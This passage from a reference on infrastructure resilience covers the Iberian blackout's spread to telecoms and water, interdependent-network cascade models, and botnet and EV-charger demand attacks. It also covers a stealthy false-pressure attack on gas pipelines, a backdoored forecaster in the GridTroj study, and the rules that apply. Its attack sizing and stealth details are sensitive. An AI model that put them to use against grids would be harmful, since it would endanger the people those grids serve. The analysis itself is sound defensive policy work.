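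Mobile networks failed more slowly. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used signal data from phones in Portugal to measure how many customers had no service at all. The share rose from below 0.1 percent to more than 10 percent within two hours, and passed a third that evening as batteries and generators ran out. The operators differed greatly:

| Operator | Highest share of customers without service | Course of the failure |
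|---|---|---|
| DIGI | More than 90% | Collapsed within four hours and stayed down for over a day |
| Vodafone | Almost 70% | Peaked about eight hours after the power failed |
| NOS | Nearly 30% | Peaked early and stayed there until power returned |
| MEO | Just over 16% | Rose late because many sites had large batteries |

Demand on mobile networks also rose as people whose home internet routers had lost power switched to their phones, while operators were shutting down 5G equipment to save battery power. Emergency calls were severely restricted on landlines but still worked wherever at least one mobile network did, according to Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025).

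Backup power protects only the equipment connected to it. *SPARC* (2026) reports that data centres in both countries switched to their own power and kept running, but traffic at four major internet exchanges still fell by 33 to 70 percent. This was probably partly because homes and offices had no power for their own equipment. The disruption also reached networks in Morocco and Angola, which had power but depended on connections through the peninsula. *SPARC* also notes that the industry standard requires data centres to store 12 hours of fuel, while parts of Spain waited 16 hours for the grid. A centre in those areas with only the required fuel would have shut down four hours before power returned unless someone refuelled it.

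Water utilities reported interruptions and pressure losses, and their recovery depended on their backup systems, according to Bluefield Research's *Spain’s Blackouts Strain Water Utilities* (2025). The Portuguese grid operator prioritized hospitals, security forces, water supply and transport as it restored power (REN, *Power supply restored in northern Greater Porto and Santarém region*, 2025).

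The loss of communications then slowed the restart of the grid. The grid operators' own voice systems kept working, but those of some local distribution companies and power stations failed. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's transmission grid at about 4 a.m. The experts recommend that grid operators and important power stations be able to communicate for at least 24 hours without relying on public networks.

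Governments have proposed longer-lasting backups for other services too. In June 2026 Spain announced a decree, due by the end of the year, that would require mobile operators to keep 75 percent of the population covered for four hours during a power cut. The most important control centres would need 24 hours of backup (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil*, 2026). Four hours would cover most ordinary power cuts, but in the 2025 blackout the batteries would have run out long before power returned to much of Spain. In Portugal, a draft parliamentary report recommends 72 hours of backup for critical infrastructure such as hospitals (Lusa, *Working group calls for 72-hour energy autonomy after a blackout*, 2026).

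### When two networks need each other

Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) modelled this kind of mutual dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, using Italy's 2003 blackout as their example. In their account, power station failures disabled parts of a communications network, which caused more power stations to shut down.

The model has a power network and a communications network with equal numbers of nodes. Each power node is paired with one communications node, and the two depend on each other, so if either fails, both do. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the largest group of working nodes in its own network.

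Suppose a substation fails. The communications node it supplies fails too, and two other communications nodes lose their only connection to the main group. Those two nodes then fail, along with the two substations that depend on them. Those losses may isolate more substations, and failures keep passing between the two networks until no more nodes are cut off.

If links are placed at random, with an average of *k* per node, and a share *p* of the nodes survives the initial damage, the share *x* still working at the end satisfies

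*x* = *p*(1 − *e*⁻ᵏˣ) for one network alone

*x* = *p*(1 − *e*⁻ᵏˣ)² for two networks that depend on each other

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working group. In the second equation it is squared because a node needs such a link in both networks. With four links per node, the equations give these results:

| Nodes lost at the start | Still working, one network | Still working, two dependent networks |
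|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | Almost none |
| 70% | 9% | Almost none |

The single network shrinks steadily, but the pair collapses between 38 and 39 percent. An operator who watched only the share of nodes still working would get little warning of the collapse.

### Batteries, tanks and manual control

The main objection to the model is that real dependence is seldom total or immediate. Many substations can run for a while without communications, and many communications sites have batteries. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) found that when few enough nodes depend on the other network, the networks fail gradually rather than abruptly.

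Links between networks can also prevent failures. Korkali and colleagues (2017) compared the simple model with more detailed simulations of a power grid and its communications network. In all but the most extreme case, closer coupling made the grid less vulnerable, because operators could use the communications network to contain cascading failures. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) likewise warns that models based only on which nodes are connected can mislead, since failures also depend on how people and equipment operate.

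The Iberian blackout fits the objection better than the model. The power grid collapsed in under 90 seconds for electrical reasons, before any phone mast had run out of battery. Most of the later failures spread from electricity to everything else. Failures elsewhere did affect the grid in return, but they delayed its recovery and did not spread the blackout.

Whether a failure spreads to another network depends largely on whether the outage outlasts the stored supply. The water tower in the earlier example could last seven and a half hours without its pump, so the town would still have water throughout a six-hour power cut. A sixteen-hour cut would leave it without water for eight and a half hours unless someone brought a generator or customers used less.

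Even with stored supplies, a failure can be sudden. If a thousand phone masts with four-hour batteries lose mains power together, they all stop working about four hours later. Kehoe found signs of this in Vodafone's network, where service dropped in steps as groups of sites with similar batteries lost power.

### Electric cars and other large appliances

Electric cars connect transport to the grid in both directions. A charged car can keep going through a blackout, unlike an electric train, but its driver eventually needs a working charger. In the other direction, anyone who controls many chargers can change electricity demand without touching the grid company's equipment.

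*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) studies this kind of attack when it is carried out through a botnet, a large group of compromised devices controlled by one attacker. The devices are internet-connected air conditioners and heaters. In a simulation of the Polish grid in summer 2008, raising demand by 1 percent set off 263 line failures and cut off 86 percent of demand. The attacker would need about 210,000 air conditioners. The devices would not have to send false readings, since the extra demand would be real.

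Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* that such simulations left out much of the equipment that protects a grid. They included it in a model of a North American grid with more than 5,000 buses. Some attacks split the grid or forced it to shed load, but the protective equipment prevented a complete blackout in a wide range of cases. Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) then argued in *MaDIoT 2.0* that an attacker who knows the state of the grid could do more harm by choosing when and where to switch the devices.

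Load shedding helped save the simulated American grid, but it could not stop the overvoltage in Spain during the Iberian blackout. An attacker who switched off many appliances at once would reduce the load on the lines and raise the voltage, and protections designed for sudden rises in demand might not be enough.

### How many chargers an attacker would need

Operators in continental Europe keep enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. A home charger typically draws about 7 kilowatts (kW), so matching that loss would take

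3,000,000 kW ÷ 7 kW ≈ 430,000 chargers

all starting within seconds of one another. Each would need a car plugged in that was not already charging. If that were true of one compromised charger in five, the attacker would need control of more than 2.1 million.

Even then, the reserve is meant to handle a change of this size. By the earlier rule of thumb of 18 gigawatts per hertz, the grid's frequency would fall by about 0.17 hertz. Automatic load shedding begins at 49 hertz, and reaching that level would take about 2.6 million chargers starting together, or fewer if the grid was already weakened.

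Overloading a neighbourhood would take far fewer chargers. If a local transformer can supply 400 kW and its customers are using 250 kW, 22 chargers drawing 7 kW each would add 154 kW and overload it if they started together. The street might lose power, but the rest of the grid would barely be affected.

The danger therefore depends on how many chargers one intruder can control. Breaking into hundreds of thousands of homes separately would be slow, but a charging company may manage that many chargers from one central system, which would then be the weak point. Using only public data about Manhattan's chargers and grid, Acharya, Dvorkin and Karri (2020) concluded that there were too few electric cars for such an attack at the time, but that it would become practical as their number grew.

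False traffic data could also shift electricity demand by sending drivers to different charging stations. The chargers limit this effect, because a station with ten 150 kW chargers can draw at most 1.5 MW for charging, however many cars are waiting. Extra cars would mostly queue, causing a transport problem rather than an electrical one. The grid could still have trouble if its operator had assumed that several stations on the same line would not all be full at once. In their 2026 routing study, Eghtesad and colleagues measured the extra travel time that false data caused, but not where the diverted drivers would charge.

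### A small, lasting loss from a gas pipeline

Gas pipelines are another link, because many power stations burn gas. In *A Bilevel Optimization Framework for Adversarial Control of Gas Pipeline Operations*, Katale, Gao and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack that lowers deliveries by a few percent instead of stopping them.

The first test network had three gas sources and three customers, with compressors and valves between them. The operator measured pressure at only some points and estimated the rest. At each step, a controller used the estimate to predict pressures over the next several steps and chose compressor and valve settings to keep those pressures close to target. It then repeated the calculation with new readings. The controller used equations for gas flow and contained no learned model.

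The attacker altered only the pressure readings, and the controller adjusted real equipment in response. The attacker chose false readings that would make these adjustments reduce the gas delivered, while keeping the mismatch between readings and estimates below the alarm threshold.

Over the eight-hour attack, gas deliveries fell by 4.15 percent on average and 8.57 percent at worst, without triggering the alarm. On a second network of 24 nodes, based on European pipeline data, a standard detector raised only occasional alarms. If a 400 MW power station's output fell in proportion to its gas supply, it would lose about 17 MW on average and 34 MW at worst. A grid's reserve could easily cover that loss at one station, but the same loss at many stations on a cold evening would use up reserve needed for other faults.

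Katale and colleagues did not simulate any power stations, so this last step is untested. They also gave the attacker an exact model of the pipeline, and a less accurate one would usually make the attack weaker and easier to detect. Calculating the attack took a median of about 42 minutes on the smaller network and an hour on the larger one, so the attacker would have to prepare it in advance from forecasts of demand.

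### Where a learned model would change the outcome

None of the main causes the Iberian panel identified involved a learned model. In the first stage, while the voltage was rising, a learned controller could have slowed the cascade by making plants absorb more reactive power within seconds. Ordinary automatic controls can also do this, and the panel recommends those. But a learned controller trained only on normal days might have responded wrongly to voltages outside its training data.

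Learned models could speed up a failure if they made many devices act together. If thousands of chargers follow the same price forecast, one falsely low forecast could start them all at once, much as the factories described earlier might all run at the wrong hour. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes this kind of herding among AI trading agents in a future power grid, in a scenario based on reasoning rather than experiment.

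Elsewhere, a model might only pass the failure on. If a learned forecaster replaced the equations in the gas pipeline's controller, it could turn the same false pressure readings into similar wrong settings. The attacker would need a different calculation to manipulate it, but the gas would still go missing because the controller relied on the readings.

Direct tests of these effects across sectors are scarce. The closest is the GridTroj study, in which a backdoored forecast led planning software to interrupt vehicle charging on a simulated power network. The simulation did not include the effect on drivers' journeys.

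There is more evidence about recovery within the power grid itself. In the restoration simulated by Chao and colleagues, a forecast error of less than 1 percent made one microgrid's plan fail. A similar error after a real blackout could delay power to water pumps and phone masts while their stored supplies ran out.

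## What official rules require of devices, links and learned models

The attacks described so far usually involve a weak node, a link that carries its data and sometimes a learned model that uses the data. Most official rules cover only one or two of these. Some rules are binding, meaning a regulator can penalise an operator for breaking them, while others are only advice.

### Links and monitoring on the North American grid

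The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the grid in the United States and much of Canada. Once the US regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), approves a standard, American operators have to follow it.

NERC's *CIP-012-2* requires operators to have a plan for protecting the live data exchanged between control centres from disclosure, alteration and loss, and for restoring failed links. Operators can choose their own method of protection. The examples given include encryption and physically restricting access to the unencrypted parts of the network. The standard took effect on 1 July 2026, according to a notice from the Texas grid operator, ERCOT (2026).

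The standard does not cover the link between a substation's RTU and the control centre. It also exempts a control centre that sends data only about the power plant or substation where it is located. A wind farm with its own control room could therefore send unprotected readings to the grid operator without breaking this standard. Even on a link the standard covers, the protection does not help if the sender is compromised.

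NERC's *CIP-015-1* requires operators to monitor traffic inside their protected networks, look for unusual activity and evaluate what they find. They must also protect data on unusual activity from deletion and keep it until they have dealt with the activity. Keeping such data would have helped the investigators in Poland, who had lost much of their evidence.

FERC approved this standard in 2025 but considered it too narrow. An attacker could first compromise a system outside the protected network, such as one that controls logins or door locks, and then enter "under the guise of a trusted communication", in the words of the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025). FERC approved a wider version, CIP-015-2, on 10 August 2026. According to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*, control centres must comply with the first version from 1 October 2028, and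 the last sites covered by the wider one have until October 2031 to do so. Dragos, which sells monitoring products, found adequate monitoring in only 46 percent of the industrial environments it assessed.

This kind of monitoring could expose an intruder who moves from device to device. It is less useful against false data, as the tests by Hoque and colleagues showed, because a false value does not change the pattern of traffic.

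### What NIS2 requires in Europe

The EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services is the NIS2 directive of 2022, which covers energy, transport, drinking water and waste water, among other sectors. Each member state implements it through national law.

NIS2 is less specific than the North American standards but covers more of an organisation's equipment. Organisations must manage risks to all the computer systems they use to provide their services, including field devices and links. They must have backups, access control and supply-chain security, with encryption and multi-factor authentication "where appropriate". The directive does not require a power plant to isolate devices on a private mobile network, but a plant that had properly assessed its supplier's network might have found the problem.

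Organisations must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. These deadlines do little good if nobody recognises at first that the incident is an attack, as happened at the smaller Polish plant.

### How 300 small solar farms can fall outside the rules

Size thresholds spare small organisations the cost of compliance. They work well when the harm from an attack depends on the size of the site, but not when an attacker can hit many small sites at once.

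NIS2 generally applies to organisations with at least 50 employees, or with both a turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million. Suppose 300 solar farms of 10 megawatts (MW) each belong to 300 different companies with five employees each. A farm that produces 10,000 megawatt-hours a year and sells them at €60 each earns €600,000, so none of these companies would normally have to comply. A company that owned 16 such farms would still have a turnover of €9.6 million. A farm that belongs to a large energy group would usually count as part of the group, and a government can apply the rules to a small organisation whose failure would be especially serious.

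The North American standards would not cover these farms either. They sort equipment into high, medium and low impact, and a power plant generally needs at least 1,500 MW at one location to count as medium. NERC has begun to register solar and wind plants that were previously too small, but only those of about 20 MW or more.

At noon on a sunny day, the 300 farms could together produce 3,000 MW. That is twice the medium-impact threshold, and equal to the sudden loss that continental Europe's fast reserve is meant to cover. If all the farms used the same flawed gateway, an attacker might be able to disconnect them at the same time. The thresholds apply to each plant or company separately, so they do not account for a shared weakness.

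NERC vice president Soo Jin Kim, quoted by the American Public Power Association, said that low-impact systems and the newly registered plants play a critical role but fall outside the rules for medium- and high-impact systems, "representing a security risk".

### New duties for low-impact sites

NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022) examined coordinated attacks on small sites, and its recommendations led to a new standard, CIP-003-11. Most of the grid's computer systems rank as low impact, according to FERC's order approving the standard (Federal Register, 2026). Operators will have to authenticate remote users of these systems, protect passwords and other login details in transit, and detect malicious traffic to or between sites. The previous detection requirement covered only suppliers' connections.

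These controls would apply to the first part of a route like the one in Poland, where a password was enough to get through a wind farm's firewall. However, the order does not list a second login check among the new requirements. The order took effect on 26 May 2026, but a separate implementation plan sets the date by which operators must comply.

Two members of the public told FERC that the standard was too weak. Tammer Haddad objected that it requires operators to detect attacks but not to respond to them. Haddad also suggested creating shared regional security centres and supporting small utilities. Michael Ravnitzky wanted FERC to set deadlines for responding to attacks and to make operators divide up their networks, so that an intruder at a minor site could not move on to an important one. FERC replied that operators of low-impact systems must already have incident response plans and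 that the new controls should make it harder for intruders to move between sites. It encouraged NERC to work on response times, but declined to recommend a federal task force for small utilities because that was outside the scope of the decision.

### Cost, old equipment and small staffs

Operators have practical reasons to resist new duties. Secure components are expensive, and a water utility with two plant operators cannot also watch network traffic around the clock. Installing monitoring equipment at a substation may require an outage, and a power company may have hundreds of substations spread over a large area.

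FERC expects each of the 1,673 organisations affected by CIP-003-11 to spend 154 hours on paperwork over three years, which is about four weeks' work for one person and costs $14,938. For the 406 small organisations among them, it estimates about $19,000 more each to put the standard into practice, bringing the total to $33,938 each, or about $13.8 million for all 406. FERC does not consider this a significant burden. The $33,938 is an average, and an organisation with old equipment at many sites could pay much more.

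Six trade associations supported the standard as written, but they and NERC opposed a further study of threats to low-impact systems, saying it would duplicate work already under way. FERC agreed with them. Regulators have mostly responded to concerns about cost by letting operators choose their own methods and giving them time to comply. CIP-015-2, for instance, applies to control centres first and to scattered smaller sites later. The extra time makes compliance easier but leaves those smaller sites without the required monitoring for up to five more years.

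### Changes since the Polish attack

FERC approved CIP-003-11 and CIP-015-2 after the December 2025 attack, but neither was a response to it. NERC had submitted CIP-003-11 in December 2024, and in mid-2025 FERC had ordered the extension that became CIP-015-2.

The most direct official response in the United States was advice. In an alert reproduced by Manufacturing Business Technology, CISA and the Department of Energy urged operators to change default passwords and to require their installers and suppliers to do the same. They also urged operators to install updates that let devices verify their firmware, or else plan for the loss of devices that an attacker has made unusable. The alert cited a CISA directive on internet-facing equipment that its makers no longer support, which binds federal agencies but not private utilities. The recommendations from CERT Polska are also advice.

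### Which learned models the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only one of these laws written specifically for AI. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways come under separate product rules.

Whether a model counts therefore depends on the definition of "safety component", which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed in July. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

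This leaves many of the models described earlier in doubt:

- *A traffic signal controller* mainly reduces delay, and separate hardware prevents conflicting green lights. It may therefore not be a safety component.
- *A demand forecaster* helps an operator choose power stations cheaply, but a forecast that is far too low could lead to load shedding. Lawyers could argue either way.
- *A detector of unsafe water* probably qualifies, because its purpose is to protect health. The Act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so a detector that looks only for intruders probably does not.

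Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Their security measures must, where appropriate, prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. These correspond closely to what this reference calls poisoning and evasion. The duty falls mainly on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. A company that supplies a model or tool for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access needed to comply. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement.

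These duties do not apply yet. Those for critical infrastructure were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. The duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

Systems already in use on the starting date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A private utility could therefore install a model in November 2027 and keep it exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, and that deadline would apply to a city's traffic signals.

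### Advice on AI in control systems

The guidance that CISA and eight other agencies published in December 2025 is voluntary, but it is more practical than the AI Act about how to connect a model to real equipment. It advises operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job.

Operators should know where their training data is stored and who can change it, and should protect it from deliberate or accidental poisoning. They should send data out of the control network to the AI system instead of giving that system a permanent connection into the network, so that an attacker who compromised the AI system would have no ready-made route to the equipment. Operators should also ask suppliers which products contain AI and where the models run, and should be able to switch AI features off.

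The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. They add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Staff should learn to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or what they can see and hear. This protects well against false data unless the attacker also controls the second source. The agencies warn that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand, which water operators in several states had to do in July 2026.

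Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. But a fallback can perform worse than the model does under attack. At the simulated Cologne junction, drivers waited more than twice as long under the fixed timetable as when false queues misled the learned controller. An operator needs to test the fallback as well as the model, and decide in advance when to switch.

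### Testing for a compromised partner

The table compares what each rule covers as of December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Weak node | Data link | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-012-2 | Binding | Control centres only | Between control centres | Not mentioned |
| CIP-015-1 | Enforceable from October 2028 | High-impact and some medium-impact systems | Traffic inside protected networks | Not mentioned |
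| CIP-003-11 | Approved, with a separate compliance date | Low-impact systems | Remote logins and malicious traffic | Not mentioned |
| NIS2 | Binding through national laws | Yes, if the organisation is large enough | In general terms | Not specifically |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 | Not directly | Not directly | High-risk systems only |
| CISA guidance | Advice | In general terms | Yes | Yes |

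None of these rules explicitly requires anyone to test a learned model against false inputs from a compromised partner, such as a wind farm with a valid key, a weather company or another participant in joint training. The partner's messages would pass every check on the link, so the rules on links and logins would not be enough to stop them.

Article 15 comes closest to requiring this test. A provider that has to protect a model from inputs designed to deceive it would have good reason to run the test, and the Act separately requires providers to test high-risk systems. But the Act does not specify which attacker to assume, so a provider could test random noise, or small changes by an outsider, and never try the worst believable values from a trusted source. The studies of weather and traffic models found that a model can fail on those values even if it withstands noise or small changes.

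Grid operators already use the N-1 rule to check that the grid can withstand the loss of any one line or generator. An equivalent rule for data would have them replace the values from each outside source, one at a time, with the most harmful values it could plausibly send, and check that the resulting decisions were still safe. Operators with hundreds of sources could start with those that most affect the model's output.

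North American regulators may not address attacks on AI tools soon. NERC published a review of its standards against emerging risks in January 2026, but a survey of risks presented by its regional body Texas RE (2026) ranked attacks on AI tools 18th. Supply chains ranked first, insecure protocols tenth and weak security at low-impact sites twelfth. This order is consistent with the real attacks so far, in which intruders got in through factory passwords and exposed controllers. In Europe, much will depend on whether the delayed technical standards for the AI Act require providers to consider attacks from trusted sources that have been compromised.
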